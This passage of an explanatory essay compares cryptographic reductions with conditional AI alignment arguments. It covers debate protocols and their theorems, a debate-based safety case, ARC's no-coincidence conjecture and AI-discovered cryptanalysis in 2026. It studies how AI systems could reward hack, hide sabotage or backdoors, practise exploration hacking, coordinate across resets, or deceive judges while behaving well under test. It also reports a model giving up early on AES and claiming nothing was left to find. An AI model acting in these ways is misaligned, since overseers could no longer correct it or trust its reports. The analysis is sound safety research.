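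Nayebi assumes that the agents report honestly and that each knows which states the others can tell apart. When the agents have unlimited computing power, Nayebi also assumes that messages arrive without errors. These assumptions are favourable, so Nayebi argues that any task that takes a lot of resources in this model will take at least as many in practice. The table gives the main results up to constant factors, where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

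| Agents' computing power | How they communicate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any method | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Unlimited | Each message changes beliefs only moderately, and the agents first build a common prior in a particular way | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
| Unlimited | Nayebi's algorithm | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Limited | The agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling | At most a time exponential in D, N and M |

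The bound for any method is roughly the number of bits needed to state one number to within ε for each objective and each pair of agents. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 1%, that is about 660,000 bits, or 80 kilobytes, ignoring the constant. Developers use far more data than this to train a model. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if nearly every state of the world needs its own. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. This follows only if human values are that numerous and don't overlap much. The model assumes ideal agents, but the proof uses the worst possible objectives and priors. Real objectives may have a structure that lets agents agree with much less communication.

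The number of states, D, is a bigger concern, since a world with just 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. But D appears only in the lower bound for restricted methods, and nobody has shown that this dependence on D holds for every method. If two agents start with the same prior, they need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are, as Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 and *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) points out. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. Nayebi considers a common prior unrealistic even between two people.

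Agents with limited computing power can't calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would infer from a message. In Nayebi's model, they can look up the score of a particular state and draw samples from one another's beliefs. They use the samples to simulate how the conversation could have gone. Each further message multiplies the number of samples they need, so the time grows exponentially with the number of messages. In one example, two agents share a common prior and a single objective, and only want to be within ½ of each other with probability ½. If an outside referee must also find it hard to tell them from ideal reasoners, the formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, and the agents may need far fewer steps.

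Nayebi proves a lower bound for methods based on sampling. If two agents' priors differ by ν, they may have to draw about 1/ν samples before the first message, and setting ν to about e⁻ᴰ makes that number exponential in D. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people want, is inevitable in large state spaces, but the proof doesn't establish that much. Two agents with the same information whose priors differ by e⁻ᴰ already have almost identical estimates of any score, so they meet the agreement condition before they begin unless ε is just as small. The bound measures how many samples it takes to notice a very rare difference. That matters if a single rare event would be a catastrophe, and it supports Nayebi's advice to concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes do the most harm. But the model contains no training process, so it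 doesn't show how often training would lead a system to exploit such a difference.

Limited agents can also agree quickly if they don't have to imitate ideal reasoners. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a model and a person, such as a doctor, who predict the outcome of a new case every day and take turns revising their predictions. The paper replaces ideal rationality with a condition called conversation calibration. Across all the days on which one party said v′ in a given round and the other replied v, the outcome must average v. An efficient algorithm can make any predictive model meet this condition, up to a small error.

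On those days, replying v instead of repeating v′ reduces the average squared error by exactly (v − v′)². So each round in which v and v′ differ by more than ε reduces the error by more than ε². The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. If a fraction δ of days lasted for K rounds without agreement, the total reduction would be at least Kδε², so K can be at most 1/(δε²). Aaronson proved the same bound for ideal reasoners with a common prior, but the parties here need no prior. If they only tell each other which action they recommend, and want to agree on an action whose value is within ε of the best, the limit falls to 1/(δε), or 100 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1.

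The guarantee holds for most days over a long period, and both parties must learn the true outcome at the end of each day. A doctor usually finds out whether a patient recovered, but an overseer who approves a computer design with a hidden backdoor may never learn of the backdoor, or may learn of it only after someone has used it.

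## How do conditional alignment arguments compare with cryptographic reductions?

An overseer who may never learn whether an AI's answer was right needs another reason to trust it. One proposal is AI debate, which Christiano considered as a possible universal overseer. Researchers have proved theorems about debate, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched how a developer could use such a theorem to argue that a real system is safe. Their argument is a conditional alignment argument, which concludes that a system is safe if stated assumptions hold. A cryptographic reduction has the same form, so the two can be compared by their assumptions.

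### Debaters with unlimited power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner.

A debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to check directly, because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice says how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

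Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. If a single AI proposes a solution and nobody argues against it, a polynomial-time judge can handle only problems in NP.

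Optimal play is a strong assumption, because Bob can name the wrong half only if he knows the right count, and the fastest method the paper cites for finding it would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps here. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". For real systems, they rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

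### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that an honest debater with limited computing power can't always refute a lie, even when both sides know it is one. Its example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one, round after round, could factor the number. A winning strategy for the honest debater would therefore break RSA encryption, so computational hardness works against the overseer here, as it does with backdoors.

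Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof looks so different from the dishonest one. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where, as far as they could tell, a liar could construct an argument of this kind for every question they were studying. They saw no reliable way to distinguish it from an honest argument. The liar keeps adding relevant subclaims that have about an even chance of being true if the main answer is false. After many steps she has probably assumed something false and useful, but neither side knows where it is. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a thousand random checks will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time.

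They concluded that if the honest debater is efficient, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. In complexity terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient randomised program can check.

### Theorems for debaters with limited power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win with an efficient strategy, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It models human judgement as a black box that answers questions such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

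In the simplest version, Alice writes out an argument of T steps, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The argument has a wrong step for Bob to name exactly when it is false. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater, which makes it harder for the debater to change its story halfway through. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

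People don't always give the same answer, so a second theorem lets each judgement be random. It requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so this improves on checking every step only if K is much smaller than √T.

As with asymptotic security, knowing that the number of human judgements is constant doesn't tell a developer whether it is small enough to be practical. The protocol as written calls for 192·(150K)²·ln 100 samples of human judgement on a disputed step, which is about 20 million even for K = 1. A better analysis could probably reduce this number a great deal.

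This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters could instead split the argument repeatedly and examine only one branch, but then Alice can hide a flaw again.

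Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the branching without this weakness. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim. Bob's next estimates determine the payoff of each bet except the last, which human judgement decides.

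Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, a person then judges the subclaim that Alice picks. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know which subclaim is false.

The theorem measures computing power relative to a class of strategies for Alice, which could be all neural networks of a certain size. It has two parts, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim:

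- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and splits her claims in a ρ-stable way, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against a Bob of any size.
- For every Alice in the class, there is a somewhat larger Bob who keeps her average reward to at most Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a small error.

So Alice can expect less reward if she often lies than if she is honest. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a conclusion holds if most of 12 studies support it, and eight do. Overturning it requires at least two of the eight to be wrong. The expected number of wrong studies among the eight is at most 8ε, so the probability that two or more are wrong is at most 4ε, and ρ = 4. If the conclusion needed all 12 of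 its subclaims, ρ would be 12.

The second part doesn't need stability. If every way of splitting a true claim is unstable, false claims don't become easier to defend, but an honest Alice may lose, which makes the protocol less useful. In a mathematical proof of a million steps, for example, every step matters. Splitting it in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 and a reward of 1/2²¹, or about one in two million, which is no better than picking steps at random. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and keep this protocol for less exact evidence.

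The theorem also only shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof starts him with equal probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, so nobody can run this procedure, as with the one in the HMAC proof. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces such a Bob some other way.

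### One AI in place of two

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and use a single AI, with separate protocols for each of cryptography's standards. Earlier researchers had proved that no such protocol works for every computation that consults a black box, so most of the new protocols assume that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong.

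In the computational version, the AI lists every human judgement that the computation needs, along with its answer. It sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list and proves that the list leads to its conclusion. The overseer picks a few entries at random for people to check. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 459 checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a billion. This guarantee depends on a hardness assumption, because an AI that could make two lists with the same fingerprint could choose its answers after seeing which entries the overseer picked. Another version holds against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the overseer's work then grows with the length of the list.

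Robustness is natural if a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence, but less so for a legal contract, which both this paper and the 2023 debate paper use as an example. The 2023 paper mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. If one comma can ruin a contract, checking a sample of its passages isn't enough.

| Result | Honest side | Dishonest side | Main condition |
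|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | Both sides play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Efficient | Unlimited | Alice can write out the whole argument |
| Prover–estimator debate, honest Alice | In a chosen class | Bob of any size | Alice knows the answers, and the splits are stable |
| Prover–estimator debate, honest Bob | Somewhat larger than Alice | Alice in the chosen class | None for Bob to exist, but training has to find him |
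| Single AI, statistical version | Efficient | Unlimited | Robustness |
| Single AI, computational version | Efficient | Efficient | Robustness and a hardness assumption |

### From a theorem to a safety case

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI that does research for the company that built it. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, in which it does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. They have trained the AI by prover–estimator debate, and they want to show that it won't sabotage the research. Their argument needs all of these assumptions:

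1. Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. Training has converged on such a pair and not on a worse one.
3. The models haven't avoided trying certain strategies in order to keep training from reinforcing them, which researchers call exploration hacking.
4. A debate that follows one branch gives nearly the same result as judging every possible argument and counterargument.
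5. Judging every argument would usually lead to the truth.
6. Human judges don't make systematic errors, and the model that stands in for them during training copies them accurately.
7. Small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion.
8. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the AI is in use.
9. The AI can't cause serious harm with a few bad actions, and it can't coordinate across resets.

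A theorem about debate could support the first and fourth assumptions. The other six need different evidence, although the theorem makes the seventh precise. For the second, Buhl and colleagues point out that simple games of this kind are easy to solve, but admit this is weak evidence about training a neural network. They don't know how to rule out exploration hacking. The fifth could fail because an experienced researcher may know something without having a step-by-step argument for it. It could also fail if a debater defines a term differently in two branches that no judge sees together. The sketch offers no evidence yet for the seventh.

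The ninth assumption is harder to establish than it looks, because an average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, a run would have 10 on average, and fewer than one run in a million would have 30 or more. But an AI that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes only bad actions in the thousandth has the same error rate. The average shows only that at most a third of runs contain 30 or more bad actions. Continued training is supposed to catch a bad run early, so the developers also need evidence about how errors cluster.

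Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Comparing the assumptions

| Question | Cryptographic reduction | Debate safety case |
|---|---|---|
| How precise is the assumption? | A mathematical statement about algorithms | Mathematical for stability, informal for most of the rest |
| Can anyone refute it? | Often, by solving a public challenge | Partly, where people can check the answers |
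| Does a failure yield an algorithm for a hard problem? | Yes | No, though within the theorem it yields a better estimator |
| How much strength does the argument lose? | A factor that the proof specifies, sometimes a huge one | A huge factor in the theorem, and an unknown amount elsewhere |
| How long have others tried to break it? | Decades for factoring, much less for newer problems | Since 2018 for debate and 2025 for this protocol |

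The assumption that factoring is hard is about numbers and programs, and everyone agrees on what would make it false. Stability is just as precise once somebody has specified the subclaims and their true answers. The assumption that human judges don't make systematic errors requires a standard of correctness other than human judgement, which nobody has for many research questions. Exploration hacking falls in between in precision. Buhl and colleagues argue that it is easier to define than scheming, because it only concerns whether a model has given up reward it could have earned.

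Because of this difference in precision, conditional alignment arguments have only a partial counterpart to Naor's public challenges for refuting assumptions. Developers can test human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the judges may make different mistakes on other questions. To test for exploration hacking, developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward fell sharply, the original training hadn't found Bob's best strategies. If it didn't, developers would know only that the extra training had found no much better strategies, and Bob might be holding back again.

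Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a more direct check on their protocol. If the theorem's conditions hold and training reaches equilibrium, Alice's average reward is above a known threshold; otherwise it falls below. Developers could therefore tell from her reward whether training had worked. This is an advantage over most alignment proposals, but it depends on Bob playing nearly as well as he can, because a dishonest Alice can also earn a high reward against a weak Bob.

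A successful attack on a cryptographic system yields an algorithm for a problem that researchers already wanted to solve. The theorem about Alice and Bob has a similar structure. If Alice can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, her method gives him the correction he needs. The proof limits how many such corrections there can be and needs no hardness assumption. Failures outside the theorem are less informative. When a debater persuades a judge of something false, the failure yields no algorithm and may go unnoticed.

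The theorem is also much weaker at realistic sizes. The bound on Bob's size is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. In the example of 12 studies, q = 12 and ρ = 4. If the debaters split claims three times (d = 3), a complete debate tree ends in 1,728 small claims. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice is right at least 95% of the time, η has to be about 0.00004. Leaving out the unspecified constant factor, Bob's circuit could then need 5 × 10²¹·n gates, each of which may run Alice's model. Having a person judge all 1,728 claims would take far less work. This is only an upper bound, and a real Bob might need far fewer gates, but at these sizes the theorem is no more useful than the theorems about the Blum-Blum-Shub generator.

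The safety case is also weaker because it depends on nine assumptions, while many cryptographic proofs depend on one or two. If each of the nine has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about 39%.

Debate has also had far less scrutiny than factoring. Researchers discovered the obfuscation problem two years after the original proposal. The first version of the theorem about Alice and Bob mistakenly defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. Three new authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026, about a year after the first version. That was quick compared with the OAEP proof, where an error went unnoticed for seven years, but it shows how recent the mathematics is. Experimental evidence is also limited. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate improves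 judges' accuracy when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but as of May 2025, experiments with little information gap hadn't shown the same benefit. Most of them used a single dataset and hardly any branching.

### The missing assumption for AI agents

It is unclear what could serve as a hardness assumption for an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks). Computer security usually rests on a small set of components that behave predictably. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that an agent's security often depends on the model itself, which can respond differently to the same prompt. Training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the probability depends on the inputs. If a model blocks 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent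 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Cryptography requires an attacker's advantage to be negligible so that repeated attempts don't help. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on a probabilistic component, and suggest adding deterministic external checks.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) propose a security game for AI systems. A set of switches determines what the adversary may do, such as see the model, corrupt the training data or insert text into a prompt. The designers specify a condition φ that every answer should meet, and the adversary tries to make the system violate it. Security is then defined in the usual computational way. Designers can also split φ into parts, such as "helpful" and "harmless", build a module for each, and prove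 that the whole system is secure if the modules are.

It is harder to decide who has won this game than the encryption game, where the challenger knows the right answer because it flipped the coin. Here the challenger has to evaluate φ, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for general-purpose systems. They give the example of a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. The game works well for organising claims about narrow conditions that a program can check, for instance that an agent never sends a certain file. For broader conditions, even with a proof that secure modules make the whole system secure, we would still need a reason to believe that the modules are secure.

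### A conjecture about explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states an assumption that is as precise as any in cryptography. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The Center wanted a formal version of this idea so that people could at least ask whether it is true.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also does, so about 2ⁿ of them should. For n = 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.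 A circuit with this property should therefore have some structure that explains it.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

- for every C with the property P(C), some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

The string π serves as the explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may wrongly accept some circuits without the property, as long as they are rare. If V could never be wrong, there would be a short proof whenever a search has no solution, which most complexity theorists think is false.

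The motive is to explain neural networks. A trained network performs far better than a random one, which is also a kind of coincidence. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. Nobody would have to observe a catastrophe first. The plan can work only if a network's surprising behaviour has an explanation short enough to use.

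Hardness assumptions claim that no efficient algorithm of a certain kind exists, whereas this conjecture claims that one does. Finding V would prove it, but disproving it would be much harder. If P = NP, V could ignore π and compute directly whether C has the property, and since random circuits should almost never have it, the conjecture would be true. A disproof would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. The conjecture is precise enough to refute, but it isn't falsifiable in Naor's sense, because no public contest could settle it. Critics might have more success showing that it contradicts a standard cryptographic assumption.

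Progress on the conjecture has been modest. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. An earlier version of the conjecture, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

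Cryptography also gives a reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code except how the program behaves. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, which is why the Center wants to observe training from the start.

### What an incomplete argument is good for

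Conditional arguments about debate have been useful in one respect, because researchers could see which assumptions to attack. The 2018 theorem explicitly assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano identified what goes wrong without that assumption, the 2023 protocol fixed the problem for arguments that a debater can write out, and the 2025 protocol replaced that restriction with a stability condition. Chen and colleagues then objected to the assumption that the two debaters are equally able. Few alignment proposals without a stated theorem have improved in steps that are this easy to trace.

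Buhl and colleagues also note that a developer can combine a weak argument with others, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong and they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But independence is hard to establish, because a model that deceives human judges in debates may also behave well whenever it recognises a test.

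The value of such an argument depends on when developers write it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it. In industries with a long record of managing dangerous technology, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If developers write the case early, they can use a gap, such as the missing evidence for stability, to decide what to study or redesign. If they write it just before release, the same gap is a reason not to deploy, which they have a strong incentive to explain away.

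## Does a limit on the optimizer stay true as AI improves?

A safety case has to remain valid after release, as AI systems improve. Many guarantees in cryptography and alignment assume a limit on the adversary or optimizer, such as how many steps it can compute or how strongly it can select. Some of these limits are permanent if they exist, while others hold only for the systems of a particular year.

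### What a cleverer attacker can't change

The assumption that factoring is hard covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. An AI system running on a computer is an algorithm too, so if the assumption is true, no AI system can factor large numbers efficiently, however capable it becomes. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that the usual definitions of computational security already cover efficient AI adversaries. If an AI system finds an efficient factoring algorithm next year, the assumption is already false today.

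Our confidence in the assumption can change as AI improves, because it comes mostly from failed attacks and so depends on who tried and how hard. People celebrated the Vigenère cipher as unbreakable for three centuries, according to *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026). Suppose a new scheme starts with a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, and human experts would find such a flaw 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. If an AI system that would catch 90% of the remaining flaws also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.7%. But in the 7% of cases where the experts missed a flaw, anyone with a similar AI system can now probably find it.

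Better attackers can therefore increase our confidence in the systems they fail to break. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because engineers are now replacing the old public-key systems with new ones. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, or if we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where public-key cryptography is impossible.

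Some assumptions are only about what people know. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits, so many pairs of files must produce the same output. There is therefore a short program that prints one such pair almost instantly. Engineers who rely on SHA-256 assume that nobody can find that program. In 2006 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway described this as an assumption about human ignorance. Unlike the hardness of factoring, it can become false over time.

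Zhang asks whether cryptographers could use limits that no algorithm will ever overcome. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But this result only rules out a method that works on all inputs. A cipher uses keys of a fixed length, and a search through finitely many keys always ends. Zhang acknowledges this gap, and the security of his example cipher depends on an ordinary hardness assumption about quadratic equations.

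### Better algorithms, more hardware and new machines

A limit can fail because somebody finds a better algorithm. SIKE, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had passed the early rounds of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. In 2022 researchers found an attack that took only an hour on an ordinary PC, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

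A limit can also stop holding when the optimizer gets more resources, even if its algorithm stays the same. The machine in the earlier example, which tests 10¹⁸ keys a second, would need about 10¹³ years to try every 128-bit key. If its speed doubled every year, it would finish in about 43 years. Physical limits would probably stop the doubling long before then, but even if they didn't, each extra bit in the key would delay the attacker by another year.

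A new kind of machine changes which algorithms people can run. Quantum computers running Shor's algorithm could make RSA useless even if ordinary computers can never factor large numbers efficiently. Quantum computers help much less with key search. Lov Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to search 2¹²⁸ keys, so doubling the key length restores the original difficulty.

Such changes can also undermine limits on selection. The np bound on best-of-n sampling is a theorem, so it can't become false. But it becomes 100 times weaker if a developer raises n from 100 to 10,000, and it no longer applies if the developer switches from sampling to reinforcement learning. The developer also has to measure p, the rate at which the base model writes the bad kind of response, again for each new base model.

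### What AI systems found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports new attacks by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The main target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme in NIST's competition for systems that resist quantum computers. The other targets were versions of ciphers with fewer rounds of the repeated operation that encrypts the data. Researchers often study such versions to estimate how much security the full cipher has to spare.

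| Target | Best attack before | Attack found with Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK | About 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Fewer than 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |

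SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the HAWK attack recovers the secret key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If running time is proportional to the number of steps, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same server. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the AI model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, but they are weaker than their designers thought. NIST's list of candidates recorded HAWK's withdrawal the next day, according to the references in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

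None of these attacks affected a system in use. The attack on seven-round AES-128 requires the encryptions of about 4 × 10³¹ messages under the same key, and the full cipher has three more rounds. But the results show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no better attack exists. In the first runs on AES, the model reported that there was nothing to find because experts had studied the cipher thoroughly. It found the faster attack only after a researcher insisted that it keep looking for new ideas.

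Benchmarks can underestimate attackers for the same reason. A failed test mostly shows what a model did with the effort and instructions it received. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave five AI models 191 tasks based on real ciphers and signature schemes. The models solved most of the tasks that already had a known practical attack, but none could reproduce the control, an efficient attack that researchers had published after the models' training data ended. In the same month, Anthropic published several new attacks that models had found, so someone who looked only at the control might have underestimated what models could do.

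Checking a new attack can take longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model had found in a week. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages, so experts have to check the argument. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the theorem they care about.

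In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used hardness assumption. The hypothesis is about lists of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. Under the hypothesis, any method of deciding whether all the conditions can be true together takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. The model found a method that is faster for large enough n. Szeider worked out how large n has to be in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. On every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, the algorithm tries all the possibilities. No computer could store a larger input, so the refutation doesn't change any practical estimate based on exhaustive search.

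On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal research version of Claude. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on these lattices. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

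In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a new panel of 21 cryptographers assessed the papers. They estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The older attacks would take far fewer operations, but still too many to be practical.

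The formula and the estimate differ because asymptotic statements leave out constants. Ignoring smaller factors, the running time is n^(c·log₂ n), where n measures the size of each structured component and c depends on how many components there are. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, which gives 2^(64c). The attack would take about 2⁶⁴ operations if c were 1, and about 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while n stays at 256, whereas the new speed-up applies as n grows. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make it faster than the older attacks.

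The attack on HAWK made one specific size breakable in an afternoon, but it still takes exponential time, so it doesn't refute the claim that no polynomial-time attack exists. The module lattice result, by contrast, changed what is known about asymptotic security but left every deployed size as secure as before. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore recommended that companies already using the standards do nothing for now, since they would be more likely to lose data through a rushed mistake.

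Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, even with a quantum computer, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. The review group considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. It also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, because a failed attack is hard to interpret without those details.

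The most serious announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

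The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or say how much computing an attack would take, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the US National Security Agency called on 2 December for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. This advice is precautionary and doesn't confirm that either system is broken. Until the companies publish more, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses resemble the HAWK attack, which worked at a practical size, or the lattice result, which doesn't work at that scale.

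### Failures above the assumption

An AI system often has an easier target than a famous hard problem. A new construction has usually faced only a few reviewers, while problems such as factoring have faced decades of attacks. Lukasz Olejnik, a writer on privacy and security, used AI to examine a published scheme for computing on encrypted data. A cryptography journal had received the paper in May 2026 and published it in August. Olejnik began examining the scheme that month and found on the first day that it failed.

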